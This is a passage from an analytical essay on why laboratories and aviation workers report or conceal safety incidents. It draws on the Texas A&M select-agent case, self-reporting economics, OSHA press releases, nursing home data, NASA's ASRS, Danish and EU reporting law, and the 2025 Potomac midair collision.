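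Laboratories exempt from registration, mostly diagnostic ones that come across a select agent in a sample, sent 104 reports in 2009 and 148 in 2010, while registered institutions sent 88 and 96. (The two figures for 2010 fall 25 short of that year's total.) Exempt laboratories sent 41 percent of all the reports, so they can have sent only about 45 in the five years before 2009. CDC does not inspect these laboratories, and most of their incidents happened at biosafety level 2, a very different setting from the research that got Texas A&M into trouble. They more likely reported because they had learned that the rule applied to them than because they feared a similar scandal.

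Registered institutions still sent at least six times as many reports in 2010 as in 2004, when they can have sent no more than 16. GAO's figures show how much the program had grown by 2008:

| CDC's select agent program | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered institutions | 150 | 242 |
| Level 3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
| People approved for access | 8,335 | 10,365 |
| Inspectors | 25 | 28 |

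Reports would have roughly tripled if incidents had kept pace with the number of laboratories, but risen by only a quarter if they had kept pace with the number of approved people. The number of people is probably the better comparison because CDC attributes the vast majority of incidents to human error, although the approved people include maintenance and security staff. Growth in either number explains only part of the increase in reports. More inspectors cannot explain much of the rest, because CDC had hired only three.

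The infection counts also suggest that laboratories were reporting more of their incidents rather than having more. By September 2007, CDC had 105 reports and knew of five workers among them who had fallen ill. Henkel and colleagues counted 11 infections for 2004 to 2010, so the next 620 or so reports included only about six more. These numbers are small, but a sixfold rise in real accidents should have made more people ill. Laboratories had probably begun to report minor events they once kept to themselves.

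The scandal and the guidance are not entirely separate explanations. At the October 2007 hearing, CDC listed new guidance on theft, loss and release among the lessons of its investigations. The document that followed included a scenario about raised antibodies, the question on which CDC had disagreed with Texas A&M. GAO dates the guidance to January 18, 2008, while the National Select Agent Registry's *SA Gram* lists its posting under February 27. Public exposure may therefore have increased reporting elsewhere by pushing the regulator to explain its rules, even if it did not frighten other laboratories into reporting.

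A better test would compare public universities, whose records outsiders can often request, with private institutions not covered by open-records laws. If fear of exposure drove the increase, reports from the public universities should have risen more. The scandal did not end underreporting; experts told GAO in 2009 that many incidents very probably still went unreported.

### Exposing an accident and exposing its concealment

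The Associated Press and the Sunshine Project both embarrassed laboratories, but for different things. The Associated Press used reports that laboratories had sent to regulators, as the law required. In one, a technician at Bioqual, a company in Maryland, spent five days in quarantine at home after a bite from a ferret carrying bird flu virus. The news coverage named Bioqual even though the company had reported the bite.

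CDC officials said an infection like the one at Texas A&M could happen even in careful laboratories. The scandal was over the university's failure to report the infection for a year and the violations investigators found afterward. Fear of being caught hiding an accident gives a laboratory less reason to report it if the laboratory expects to appear in the newspaper either way. It still gives some reason, since the bite at Bioqual got a few lines in a long article, while Texas A&M lost its permission to work with select agents and paid $1 million.

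In July 2007 Hammond's group published nine accidents at other level 3 laboratories, and he described more in testimony that October. In some cases he accused the institution of concealment. He said, for example, that the University of Texas at Austin had not told the federal government about an accident with an experimental cross between bird flu and human flu. Other cases were accidents that an institution had recorded, such as a needlestick with anthrax at the University of New Mexico. Hammond acknowledged that his list was mostly skewed toward institutions that had been more open. His method could therefore punish a laboratory for recording an accident and spare one that kept no records.

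He also looked for missing records, and a request alone could have an effect. Utah State University's biosafety committee held its first meeting, an emergency one, after he asked for its minutes. There, its leaders gave members a list of projects the committee had supposedly approved over the previous six and a half years. The University of Georgia's committee apparently met for the first time a few days after his second request. Holding a meeting is not the same as reporting incidents, but it does produce minutes in which an accident could be recorded.

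This pressure depended heavily on one small group, the Sunshine Project, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* later described as defunct. A laboratory has less to fear from outside scrutiny if the group requesting its records may not last.

### What the publicity cost

Hammond called the pathogens "biological weapons agents," and his group described the Q fever results as "bioweapons infections." At the hearing, Representative Gene Green objected that the term "biological weapons agents" alarmed the public, since these organisms also occur in nature. Weyant replied that the agents on the list could be both. Texas A&M had studied brucellosis for decades because it is a disease of cattle, but some of the coverage gave little indication of this. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram (2007), for example, reported Hammond's warning that at least half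 a dozen Texas facilities were handling "biological warfare agents."

Besides honest reporting, Hammond wanted far fewer laboratories and people to handle these pathogens, and he called for Texas A&M to receive the maximum fines and lose its federal research funding. That is a legitimate position on a question of public risk, but it gave scientists reason to see a request for accident records as part of a campaign against their work, and so to resist the request.

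The publicity could also make better reporting look like greater danger. The subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, noted that more than a third of the reports had come in 2007 and asked why incidents had risen so steeply. The Associated Press also described a rising number of accidents, but reported that nobody had died and that regulators saw no risk to the public. Neither could tell from the totals how much of the rise came from laboratories becoming more willing to report. CDC told the same hearing that the 105 reports included no confirmed theft or loss and only three confirmed releases. If the public treats every additional report as another failure, an institution that starts reporting properly will look worse than one that doesn't.

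Joseph Kanabrocki, a biosafety official at the University of Chicago, complained that people sometimes imagine scientists as "cowboys doing sloppy work." CIDRAP News reported the figures behind his objection. Registered select agent laboratories averaged 1.6 infections a year per 10,000 approved workers, while other scientific research workplaces had between 15.9 and 22.3 occupational illnesses per 10,000. The comparison favors the laboratories because it counts only infections with a short list of pathogens for them, but work-related illness in general for the other workplaces. The laboratory rate also includes many approved workers who never handle cultures, and it omits unreported infections. But even a true rate several times higher would not support the impression that such infections were common.

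The suspension also stopped vaccine research in laboratories that had no part in the *Brucella* experiment, and eight months later they still had no permission to resume. CDC had good reason to intervene after what its investigators found, but other institutions could see what a late report had led to. At the hearing, Richard Besser, a senior CDC official, said the agency did not want fear of penalties to make laboratories less open. Davis, whose university would soon pay the program's largest penalty to date, told the subcommittee that "no fault reporting" was a valid idea and that Congress should pursue it.

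## When the threat of publicity suppresses reports and when it draws them out

Texas A&M's silence about an infection eventually cost it $1 million, but a laboratory deciding whether to report an incident does not know whether anyone will find out. Economists have studied the same choice among polluters, drivers who cause accidents and companies that break safety rules. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, treat it as a comparison of two penalties. An authority examines only some of the people who might have caused harm. Those it catches pay a large fine, while those who come forward pay a smaller one for certain. People report if the smaller fine does not exceed the large fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. The same rule holds for accidents, such as chemical leaks at a firm that took precautions against them.

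In their basic model, a fine is the only cost of reporting. A laboratory also has to consider paperwork, embarrassment and press coverage, and it may gain something from a report, such as early treatment for a worker or help in fixing a fault. With these added, it pays to report when:

cost of reporting − benefit of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of discovered concealment

These invented figures illustrate the rule. Reporting an incident costs a laboratory 10 and brings a benefit of 2. If the laboratory conceals the incident, it runs a 5 percent chance of discovery, which would cost it 100.

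| Situation | Net cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little outside scrutiny | 10 − 2 = 8 | 5% × 100 = 5 | Conceal |
| A watchdog raises the chance of discovery to 15% | 10 − 2 = 8 | 15% × 100 = 15 | Report |
| The watchdog also publishes every report, which raises the cost of reporting to 30 | 30 − 2 = 28 | 15% × 100 = 15 | Conceal |

So the same watchdog can draw out reports by looking for hidden incidents and suppress them by publishing the ones that laboratories admit. If publication adds 20 to a laboratory's losses, the laboratory still loses less by reporting than by concealing as long as the watchdog publishes fewer than 35 percent of reports. Concealed incidents would presumably make the news too once someone found them, which would raise the loss from discovery from 100 to 120. But with a 15 percent chance of discovery, the expected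 loss from concealment would be only 18, still well below the 28 from a published report. If the watchdog published every report, it would have to find more than 23 percent of concealed incidents before laboratories lost less by reporting.

The number of reports can also move in the opposite direction from safety. A laboratory picks whichever course harms it less, so the harm it suffers from an incident is the smaller of the two figures, which is 5 with little scrutiny, 8 with the watchdog, and 15 when the watchdog publishes everything. The laboratory in the last row therefore has the strongest reason to prevent incidents, even though it reports none of them. It may still fail to prevent them, because it learns nothing from other laboratories that are staying silent for the same reason.

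No-blame reporting can draw out reports but weaken the incentive to prevent incidents. If a promise of leniency cut the laboratory's loss from reporting from 10 to 4, it would report even without a watchdog, because its net loss would be 2, compared with 5 if it concealed the incident. But with only 2 to lose from an incident, it would have less reason to avoid one. Kaplow and Shavell avoid this problem by setting the fine for people who report equal to the expected fine for those who don't, which leaves the incentive to take care unchanged. The problem matters little for a worker who pricks her own finger, since the risk of infection already gives her a reason to be careful. It matters more for an institution deciding whether to pay for training or safer equipment.

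### Why threats rarely draw out near misses

Kaplow and Shavell distinguish between an authority that knows harm has occurred and is looking for the person responsible, and one that has to examine people to learn whether anything happened. When a worker is in hospital with a rare infection, investigators may already know that harm has occurred. A near miss, such as a splash that lands on the bench instead of in someone's eyes, leaves no wound, illness or missing vial. Investigators would have to examine people to learn about it, and they usually have no reason to start.

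Suppose the chance of discovering a near miss is 0.5 percent and the other figures are those of the first row. The expected penalty for concealment is then 0.5, against a net loss of 8 from reporting. Even if a watchdog tripled the chance of discovery, the expected penalty would rise to only 1.5. At the original 0.5 percent, punishment alone would make reporting worthwhile only if the penalty for hiding a near miss reached 1,600, which is 16 times the penalty for hiding an incident in the earlier example. Regulators are unlikely to punish silence about a harmless event so severely, and few rules require laboratories to report near misses at all. Where reporting is voluntary, silence carries no penalty, so people report only if they expect to gain more than they lose.

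This also explains why immunity has to be generous. Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, if the chance of detection is 5 percent, someone who reports can pay at most 5 percent of the fine for concealment. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the fine has to be cut by at least 99.5 percent, which is practically full immunity. Kaplow and Shavell observe that real discounts are often modest even when detection is far from certain. In 2010 GAO suggested that limited immunity could give laboratories more incentive to report incidents with select agents. But a regulator can waive only its own penalties, so someone who reports may still face an angry supervisor or a newspaper story.

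The other way to draw out reports of near misses is to make reporting more useful to the person who does it. Pierobon (2026), in *Trusting the Process*, argues that voluntary reporting in aviation depends on the belief that a report will bring a meaningful response. A laboratory can respond by, for example, fixing a loose fitting that a technician reported. But much of the benefit of a report goes to people in other laboratories who avoid the same mistake. The technician gets nothing from that, so she may stay silent even when her report would help others far more than it would inconvenience her.

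### The worker decides before the institution

The example treats the laboratory as one person, but workers and institutions decide separately whether to report and have different things to lose. Angelucci and Han, who study the reporting of corporate crime, find that leniency schemes for companies that come forward reduce the company's penalties and often protect its employees too. Schemes for employees are rare and don't address the company's penalties systematically. Although a laboratory accident such as a needlestick is not a crime, leniency toward a university similarly does little for a student who fears her supervisor.

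The effect of public exposure on workers depends on how managers respond. Managers may urge staff to report everything so that no journalist can surprise them, or they may let staff know that they don't want any incidents. In the second case, publicity could make the institution more open and still reduce what outsiders learn. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that workers report 60 of every 100 incidents and the institution passes on half of those, so outsiders hear of 30. Fear of a scandal then leads the institution to pass on 90 percent of the reports it receives, but managers frighten workers, who now report only 30 incidents. Outsiders then hear of 27, and the institution hears of 30 instead of 60.

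Some laboratory workers seem to take their institution's interests into account. For *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, Vijayan (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked with infectious agents at biosafety level 2. ("Just culture" is the aviation industry's term for a no-blame approach that still punishes willful violations.) Twelve said their organization had a reporting system but that people used it only for serious incidents. They first made what Vijayan calls a "mental risk assessment." Common reasons for staying silent included blame, the prospect of looking clumsy, complicated paperwork, fear of losing the job, and an employer's zero-incident policy. One person added that silence keeps the department from being investigated.

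Two of the incidents they described show how the assessment works. In one, a worker handling dengue virus felt a needle scratch through a glove but found no mark on the finger and did not report it, although the laboratory's protocol required it. In the other, vials of HIV burst as a worker without safety goggles took them out of a liquid nitrogen tank, and drops got into the worker's eyes. Reporting had an obvious benefit because the worker needed medical attention, but the worker still hesitated to tell the supervisor for fear of a scolding, and a colleague had to do a lot of persuading.

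The list of common reasons does not include press coverage. Vijayan did not ask about it directly, so some workers may have had it in mind, but the consequences they mentioned mostly came from people they worked with. Vijayan recruited participants from a personal network, so the interviews cannot show how common any of these fears is. They suggest, though, that promises alone don't change behavior quickly. One supervisor who encouraged reports said that the team took two to three years to stop seeing them as negative, and that people still left out minor events.

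### What press releases did to unsafe workplaces

The best evidence that publicity can improve safety comes from ordinary workplaces, mostly factories and construction sites. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a more uniform policy on press releases about heavily fined employers. Regional offices were to issue one when the penalties from an inspection exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. OSHA's director at the time called the practice "regulation by shaming."

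Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. Employers fined just above it were probably much like those fined just below it, but were more likely to appear in the local newspaper. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers had little chance to arrange a penalty just below it. Johnson then looked at later inspections of other nearby workplaces in the same industry, because their managers were the most likely to have read the story.

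A press release led to 73 percent fewer violations at workplaces within about three miles, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Earlier research found that an OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by up to 48 percent. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does.

The online appendix to Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* puts the 73 percent reduction at 1.68 fewer violations per inspection, against an average of 2.3. The standard error is 0.64, so the true reduction could plausibly be as small as a fifth. Within 50 kilometers, the estimated reduction was about 30 percent. The improvement showed little sign of fading over three years. It also appeared larger where the main local newspaper was small, and small papers were more likely to cover a press release. This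 pattern fits the idea that the news coverage caused the improvement.

Inspectors counted these violations themselves, so employers could not improve the figures by leaving something out of a report. In the 2017 working paper version of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson found almost the same effect when counting only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. This suggests that the effect did not come mainly from the press releases changing which workplaces OSHA inspected, for example by prompting workers to complain.

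Fewer violations do not necessarily mean fewer injuries, so Johnson also counted inspections that followed a death or the hospitalization of at least three workers. In the working paper, these were 47 percent less common around employers whose fines were just above the cutoff. This estimate is too large to take literally, because crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points. Each press release would have had to prevent more serious accidents than the surrounding workplaces had on average. In the published paper, Johnson also concludes that injuries fell. A reduction is plausible given the drop in violations, but its size is very uncertain.

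Johnson's results support publicizing hazards that inspectors have found, as OSHA did. An employer who wanted to avoid this publicity had to put up the missing guardrail, and keeping quiet about accidents would not have helped much. In terms of the worked example, OSHA made it more damaging to run an unsafe workplace without making it more damaging to report an incident. The study does not test publicity for incidents that a laboratory has reported itself, as in the 2007 Associated Press article.

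Where unions were strong, a press release led to 1.77 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within 10 kilometers, but it made no measurable difference where unions were weak. Johnson infers that employers improved safety because they expected workers who read the news to demand better conditions or leave. Students and technicians whose careers depend on one scientist's recommendation may have less power to do either, so publicity might achieve less in a university laboratory.

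### When institutions supply their own scores

US nursing homes show what can happen when an institution's public score depends on its own reports. The federal agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, publishes each home's rate of falls with major injury on its Care Compare website to help people choose a home. It calculates the rate from resident assessments that the homes complete themselves. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* examined falls that had put Medicare residents in hospital with a serious injury, and found that homes had left 43 percent of these falls out of the assessments despite being required to include them.

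The nursing homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report the falls that HHS OIG examined. HHS OIG concludes that low rates probably reflect missing reports rather than fewer falls. A family that chose a home for its low rate may therefore have picked one that kept poor records.

It's less clear that the public scores caused the omissions. HHS OIG points out that homes have a reason to leave out events that lower their scores, but it did not compare these homes with homes that had no public score. Some falls may be missing because of careless paperwork. Homes omitted falls more often for short-stay residents, whose records staff might neglect once they have left. Still, the model predicts underreporting when reporting a fall is certain to make a home look worse and omitting it will probably go unnoticed. The study shows that the published rates are unreliable,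 but not whether publishing them made residents safer.

Public scores don't always have this problem. Johnson cites research in which disclosure improved restaurant hygiene, drinking water and companies' environmental performance. In the case of restaurants, at least, inspectors assign the grades, so a restaurant can't earn a good one just by not reporting its problems. A published count of laboratory incidents would be more like the nursing home figures, because the laboratory supplies the count. Counting incidents might also leave more room for judgment. It is usually clear whether an old person broke a hip, but not whether a loose breathing hose amounted to a potential exposure, and a laboratory worried about its score could settle every doubtful case in its own favor.

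HHS OIG recommended that the agency take steps to ensure the homes' data are complete, and the agency agreed. An audit is possible because these falls sent people to hospital, which created a second record. Regulators could similarly check reports of laboratory infections against workers' medical records, but a near miss leaves no second record to compare. Publishing near-miss counts would therefore encourage undetectable omissions, unless workers and managers saw a high count as a sign of good reporting.

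### Pilots who expect blame

Aviation has gone further than laboratories in reducing the personal risk of reporting, so surveys of pilots offer some evidence of what happens when that risk falls. *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* compares a survey of 539 pilots based in Europe with an earlier survey in Australia. In Europe, 84 percent of pilots trusted their airline's just culture, compared with 57 percent in Australia. Thirty-three percent of the European pilots admitted failing to report safety information or reporting less than they should have, compared with 53 percent of the Australians.

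This is what one would expect if legal protection encouraged reporting. But airlines on two continents differ in many other ways, and pilots who distrust their employer may also be less willing to admit in a questionnaire that they stayed silent. Even among the Europeans, a third had withheld something. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) summarizes interviews from 2025 in which pilots operating in Greece, where European rules also apply, described how fear of blame, stigma and career damage suppresses incident reports. Both studies measure what pilots say about reporting, not whether flights became safer.

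Another study that Kolomiiets cites found that accidents in US commercial aviation help to predict how many voluntary reports people file afterward, beyond what the earlier number of reports would predict. Accidents make the news, so publicity about one airline's crash might draw out reports from people at other airlines, perhaps because it reminds pilots why reporting matters while confidentiality keeps the risk to them low. But an accident also prompts extra training and warnings from regulators, and the finding doesn't separate their effects from that of the news. As with the select agent reports after Texas A&M, a rise in reports need not mean a rise in hazards.

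## How aviation's confidential reporting system works

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, hit a mountaintop in poor visibility, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

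The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, began inviting voluntary reports of safety problems on April 30, 1975. But the FAA can also fine pilots and suspend their licenses, and it recognized that this role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program," as quoted in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to collect and analyze the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976. The FAA still pays for it and encourages people to use it by offering protection from penalties.

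### How a report becomes a lesson

Gabriel Accascina was piloting a plane around California when he flew through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. Another radio call had blocked part of the controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter when the controller had told him to stay out. Nothing dramatic happened, but he reported the incident to ASRS. He tells the story in CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, where he recommends ASRS as a model for AI developers.

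Anyone involved in aviation can file a report, online or on paper, and there are separate forms for pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. The sender describes the event in his or her own words. A strip at the top of the form carries the sender's name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens next:

1. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how urgent it is.
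2. If it describes a continuing hazard, they send an alert, without identifying details, to an organization that can correct it.
3. They group it with any other reports of the same event and decide whether it merits full analysis.
4. An analyst may telephone the sender to clear up details.
5. NASA stamps the identity strip with the date and time of receipt, returns it to the sender and keeps no copy.
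6. Analysts remove any other identifying information, check the finished record and add it to a public database. NASA then destroys the original.

A report is therefore confidential when it arrives and anonymous by the time anyone outside NASA can read it. Once analysts have returned the strip, NASA has no name to give the FAA, a court or a journalist. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

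The analysts are active and retired pilots, along with retired controllers and mechanics, so they can recognize a hazard that the sender has only half described. NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem, but an alert is sometimes enough. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for part of a taxi route. Another alert led the FAA to discover that pilots' and controllers' charts differed on a holding pattern, where aircraft circle while they wait. These examples show the kind of fault the system can catch before it contributes to an accident, but NASA picked them as successes, so we can't tell from them how often an alert leads to a repair.

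By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, but in February 2026 it received 8,846, of which pilots sent 69 percent and controllers 3 percent. NASA issued 36 alerts that month.

Only reports that analysts select for full analysis enter the public database, which people have searched more than 420,000 times since it went online in 2006. NASA also reprints instructive reports in a monthly bulletin called CALLBACK, which is typically read more than 1.5 million times a year. Pilots can learn from a mistake without knowing who reported it or which airline that person works for. Journalists can also use the database to find evidence of a hazard, though it doesn't identify anyone to blame. NASA's staff have searched it for CBS News, looking for incidents involving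 hazardous materials.

NASA says the reports had considerable influence on a 1981 rule that bars airline crews from nonessential activities during critical parts of a flight. It also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### What the immunity covers

The FAA protects people who report in two ways. It may not use an ASRS report, or information derived from one, as grounds for a penalty, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. On its own, this would do little for a pilot whose mistake also showed up on a controller's radar, because the FAA can act on what it learns elsewhere. The FAA therefore also promises not to impose a fine or suspend a license, even if it finds a violation, as long as four conditions hold:

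- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competency.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in an enforcement action during the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when he or she learned of it or should have.

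The returned identity strip is a pilot's proof of having filed a report. The pilot can keep it private and show it only if the FAA opens a case, so the pilot decides whether the FAA ever learns of the report.

The immunity has other limits. The FAA can still record the violation. A report to NASA does not replace one that another rule requires, and air traffic controllers get most of their protections from a separate program. Pilots and the FAA can also disagree about what "inadvertent" means. AOPA, the pilots' association, offers its members legal help and urges them to file, but one of its lawyers wrote an article, *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*, about the requirement that a violation be inadvertent. Accascina's violation clearly met that requirement because it came from a misheard instruction, but a pilot who knowingly committed the same violation to save time would not qualify.

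The FAA waives the whole penalty, which gives even people who are unlikely to be caught a reason to report, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model. But the waiver benefits only people who may have broken a rule, so it gives no incentive to a mechanic who notices a confusing manual. ASRS reports therefore probably overrepresent rule violations, especially ones that somebody else may have seen.

The arrangement does not cover accidents. If someone reports one to ASRS, NASA forwards the report, with the reporter's name still on it, to the FAA and to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. Reports of crimes go to the FAA and the Justice Department. The NTSB holds public hearings, names the airline and the agencies involved, and publishes its evidence and conclusions. Aviation therefore combines confidential reporting of incidents in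 which nobody was hurt with public investigation of those that caused injuries.

The ASRS database can reveal a good deal even about harmless events. In April 2024, a pilot landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington reported flying over a helicopter about 300 feet below. The published record names the airport and quotes the pilot's account. Airliners take off or land there about 800 times a day, so naming the airport does much less to identify those involved than naming a rare pathogen would in a laboratory report.

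### Compulsory reporting in Denmark and the European Union

Danish pilots were already filing incident reports in the 1990s, but the press could obtain them on request and prosecutors could use them. According to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, controllers often did not report that two aircraft had come too close because they feared punishment. In 2000 the air traffic service, the regulator and the professional associations took the problem to parliament, which passed a new law the next year.

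Denmark's law came into force in August 2001. Unlike the American system, it requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report incidents, and makes failure to report an offense punishable by a fine. In return, nobody may prosecute or discipline them for an event they report within 72 hours, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence, or alcohol or drugs. The reports are exempt from Denmark's freedom of information law, and anyone who reveals a reporter's identity commits an offense. An employer may still retrain a controller whose skills have slipped, or take the controller off duty, but not as a punishment.

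Pilots and controllers often witness each other's mistakes. If a pilot reports a controller's error, the controller keeps the immunity only by reporting the same event. Staying silent is therefore risky because the other person may report, while reporting has little downside. A technician who works alone at a bench doesn't face this risk because nobody else sees the mistake.

The Danish regulator judged the law a success after two years. In *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), it said that it had received more than 75 percent more flight safety reports than it had of the type they replaced. Of the 3,617 reports of all kinds it received in 2002, about a quarter concerned air traffic control, including many events of a type that had previously gone unreported. Many reports described situations that could have put an aircraft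 on a runway by mistake, and the regulator and air traffic services acted on them. The regulator also published annual summaries, which attracted considerable interest within and outside aviation.

These figures show that Danes reported more, but not why. Denmark removed the threat of prosecution, closed the files to the press and made reporting compulsory at the same time, so supporters of no-blame reporting cannot credit the whole increase to the promise of immunity. The regulator was also assessing its own reform, and had changed the reporting form and categories along with the law. It did not report whether flying had become safer.

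Few other European countries offered similar protection. FlightGlobal reported that Eurocontrol, which coordinates the continent's air traffic, blamed this lack of protection for poor incident reporting in most of its member states. EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, extended Denmark's combination of mandatory reporting and protection for those who report to the whole Union. Aviation workers must report listed types of incident within 72 hours, and can report others voluntarily. Governments may not bring proceedings over an unintentional violation that they know of only because someone reported it. Employers may not punish the worker either, except for willful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk.

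However, the regulation leaves national criminal law in place, so workers may still fear prosecution. *Procedural justice for all*, a study of European aviation, notes that scholars have long argued that exposure to criminal proceedings is a major deterrent to reporting. This may be one reason a third of the European pilots in the survey described earlier admitted withholding safety information.

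### Why report counts are not accident rates

The Belgian air traffic service skeyes received 62 percent more incident reports in 2016 than in 2015. It says this was partly because the EU regulation lengthened the list of events that controllers had to report. Relative to traffic, its controllers now file ten times as many reports as in 2010, according to skeyes' *Safety culture*. The service attributes this increase to greater willingness to report rather than to more incidents.

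The number of reports depends on at least three things:

reports = flights × events per flight × share of events that someone reports

Only the middle factor, events per flight, measures danger. Dividing the number of reports by the number of flights, as skeyes does, removes the effect of traffic, but the result still depends on both events per flight and the share of events reported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that events per flight fell by half while the share reported rose from 5 to 50 percent. Reports per flight would rise fivefold even though flying had become safer.

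The American totals have the same problem. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now receives around 25 times as many. Intake fell by 39 percent in 2020, when the pandemic reduced air traffic, but the drop doesn't measure the risk on the remaining flights. Airlines can also forward copies of reports from their internal systems, which may raise the total without anyone writing an additional report. The public database is even less suitable for calculating rates, because it contains only the voluntary reports that analysts selected. A cluster of reports proves that a hazard exists and has occurred at least that many times, but it cannot show that one airport or airline is more dangerous than another.

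A survey of randomly chosen pilots can come closer to the true rate of incidents because it also reaches pilots who had nothing to report. NASA ran one between 2001 and 2004, telephoning more than 20,000 pilots to ask how often they had recently experienced events such as near collisions and bird strikes. In 2007, NASA refused to give the results to the Associated Press, saying that publication could damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. Members of Congress objected, and on December 31 NASA published a redacted version of the results without analyzing them.

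NASA had promised the pilots confidentiality, but totals would not have revealed what any of them had said. Refusing to publish them served the airlines. Critics of confidential systems can fairly cite this episode, since the agency that had protected pilots' names for three decades also tried to keep the size of the problem from the public. It is a reason for a system's rules to require, from the start, that totals and lessons be published.

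### The unused warnings before the 2025 collision

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided beside Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on a route that crossed below the approach to Runway 33, where the jet was about to land. The helicopter's instructor had twice told the controller that he had the jet in sight, but the crew were evidently unaware of the danger.

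Investigators then searched existing records for earlier close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. The figures come from NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The yearly averages for the radar data are calculated from its totals.

| Record | Period | Close calls | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 2020–2024 | 85 | 18 |
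| Controllers' voluntary reports | 2011–2023 | 26 | 2 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 2013–2024 | 90 | 8 |
| ASRS | 1988–2024 | 33 | 1 |
| Army near-miss reports | 2019–2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 2021–2024 | 15,214 | 4,681 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 2021–2024 | 85 | 26 |

In many of the 15,000 encounters, the helicopter pilot had probably agreed to watch the airplane and stay clear, which was normal practice in Washington and does not show up on radar, so the total does not show that people hid 15,000 near misses. The 85 closest encounters make a better comparison. They averaged 26 a year, while airline pilots filed 18 reports a year. The two sets both total 85 by coincidence and need not describe the same events, but pilots were clearly reporting close encounters.

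The pilots' and controllers' reports also described three hazards that were present on the night of the collision: helicopters above their permitted altitude, conflicts on the approach to runway 33, and a single controller handling airplanes and helicopters at once. There was also radio interference that night. Seventeen seconds before impact, someone in the helicopter briefly pressed a microphone switch, which blocked the controller's instruction to pass behind the jet. Accascina had reported a similar failure after his harmless mistake in California.

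The main failure came after people had reported. NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the FAA had access to most of these records and missed the risk. One of the FAA's automated systems flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, because they mostly checked for rule violations and did not normally look for voluntary reports of the same event. There was also no agreed definition of a close encounter, and Price (2026) notes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the first estimates of their number conflicted with later ones.

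Controllers at the airport had done more than file reports. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or eliminating that part of the helicopter route. Their superiors did not adopt the idea, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark the danger spots as "hotspots" on helicopter pilots' charts, but the FAA declined because it used that term only for places on the ground.

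Confidentiality made the pattern harder to see. Removing names protects a pilot from punishment, but it can also prevent a warning from reaching the other pilot involved. Airlines and the FAA pool their voluntary reports in a program that protects them as proprietary data, and even the NTSB received only general summaries. The airline that operated the jet could not see the radar data. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had been setting off collision alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. The Army did not take part in the program and did not ask the FAA for its data.

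Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, though, because anyone could read the ASRS database. The pilot who flew over the helicopter in April 2024 ended the report by asking for better separation between airplanes and helicopters. As with CDC's advice on handling meningitis bacteria, publication did not ensure that anyone acted.

The investigation also found that some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues, despite the no-blame program. Some spoke to investigators only because they had retired or soon would. Controllers at the airport said they were comfortable using their voluntary reporting system, and they had filed about 40 reports a year on all subjects. But the program apparently protected people only for filing reports, not for continuing to press their concerns with managers. Pilots in the Army brigade that operated the helicopter had submitted no hazard reports in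 the previous year. They gave investigators no reason, and the NTSB recommended a survey to find out why.

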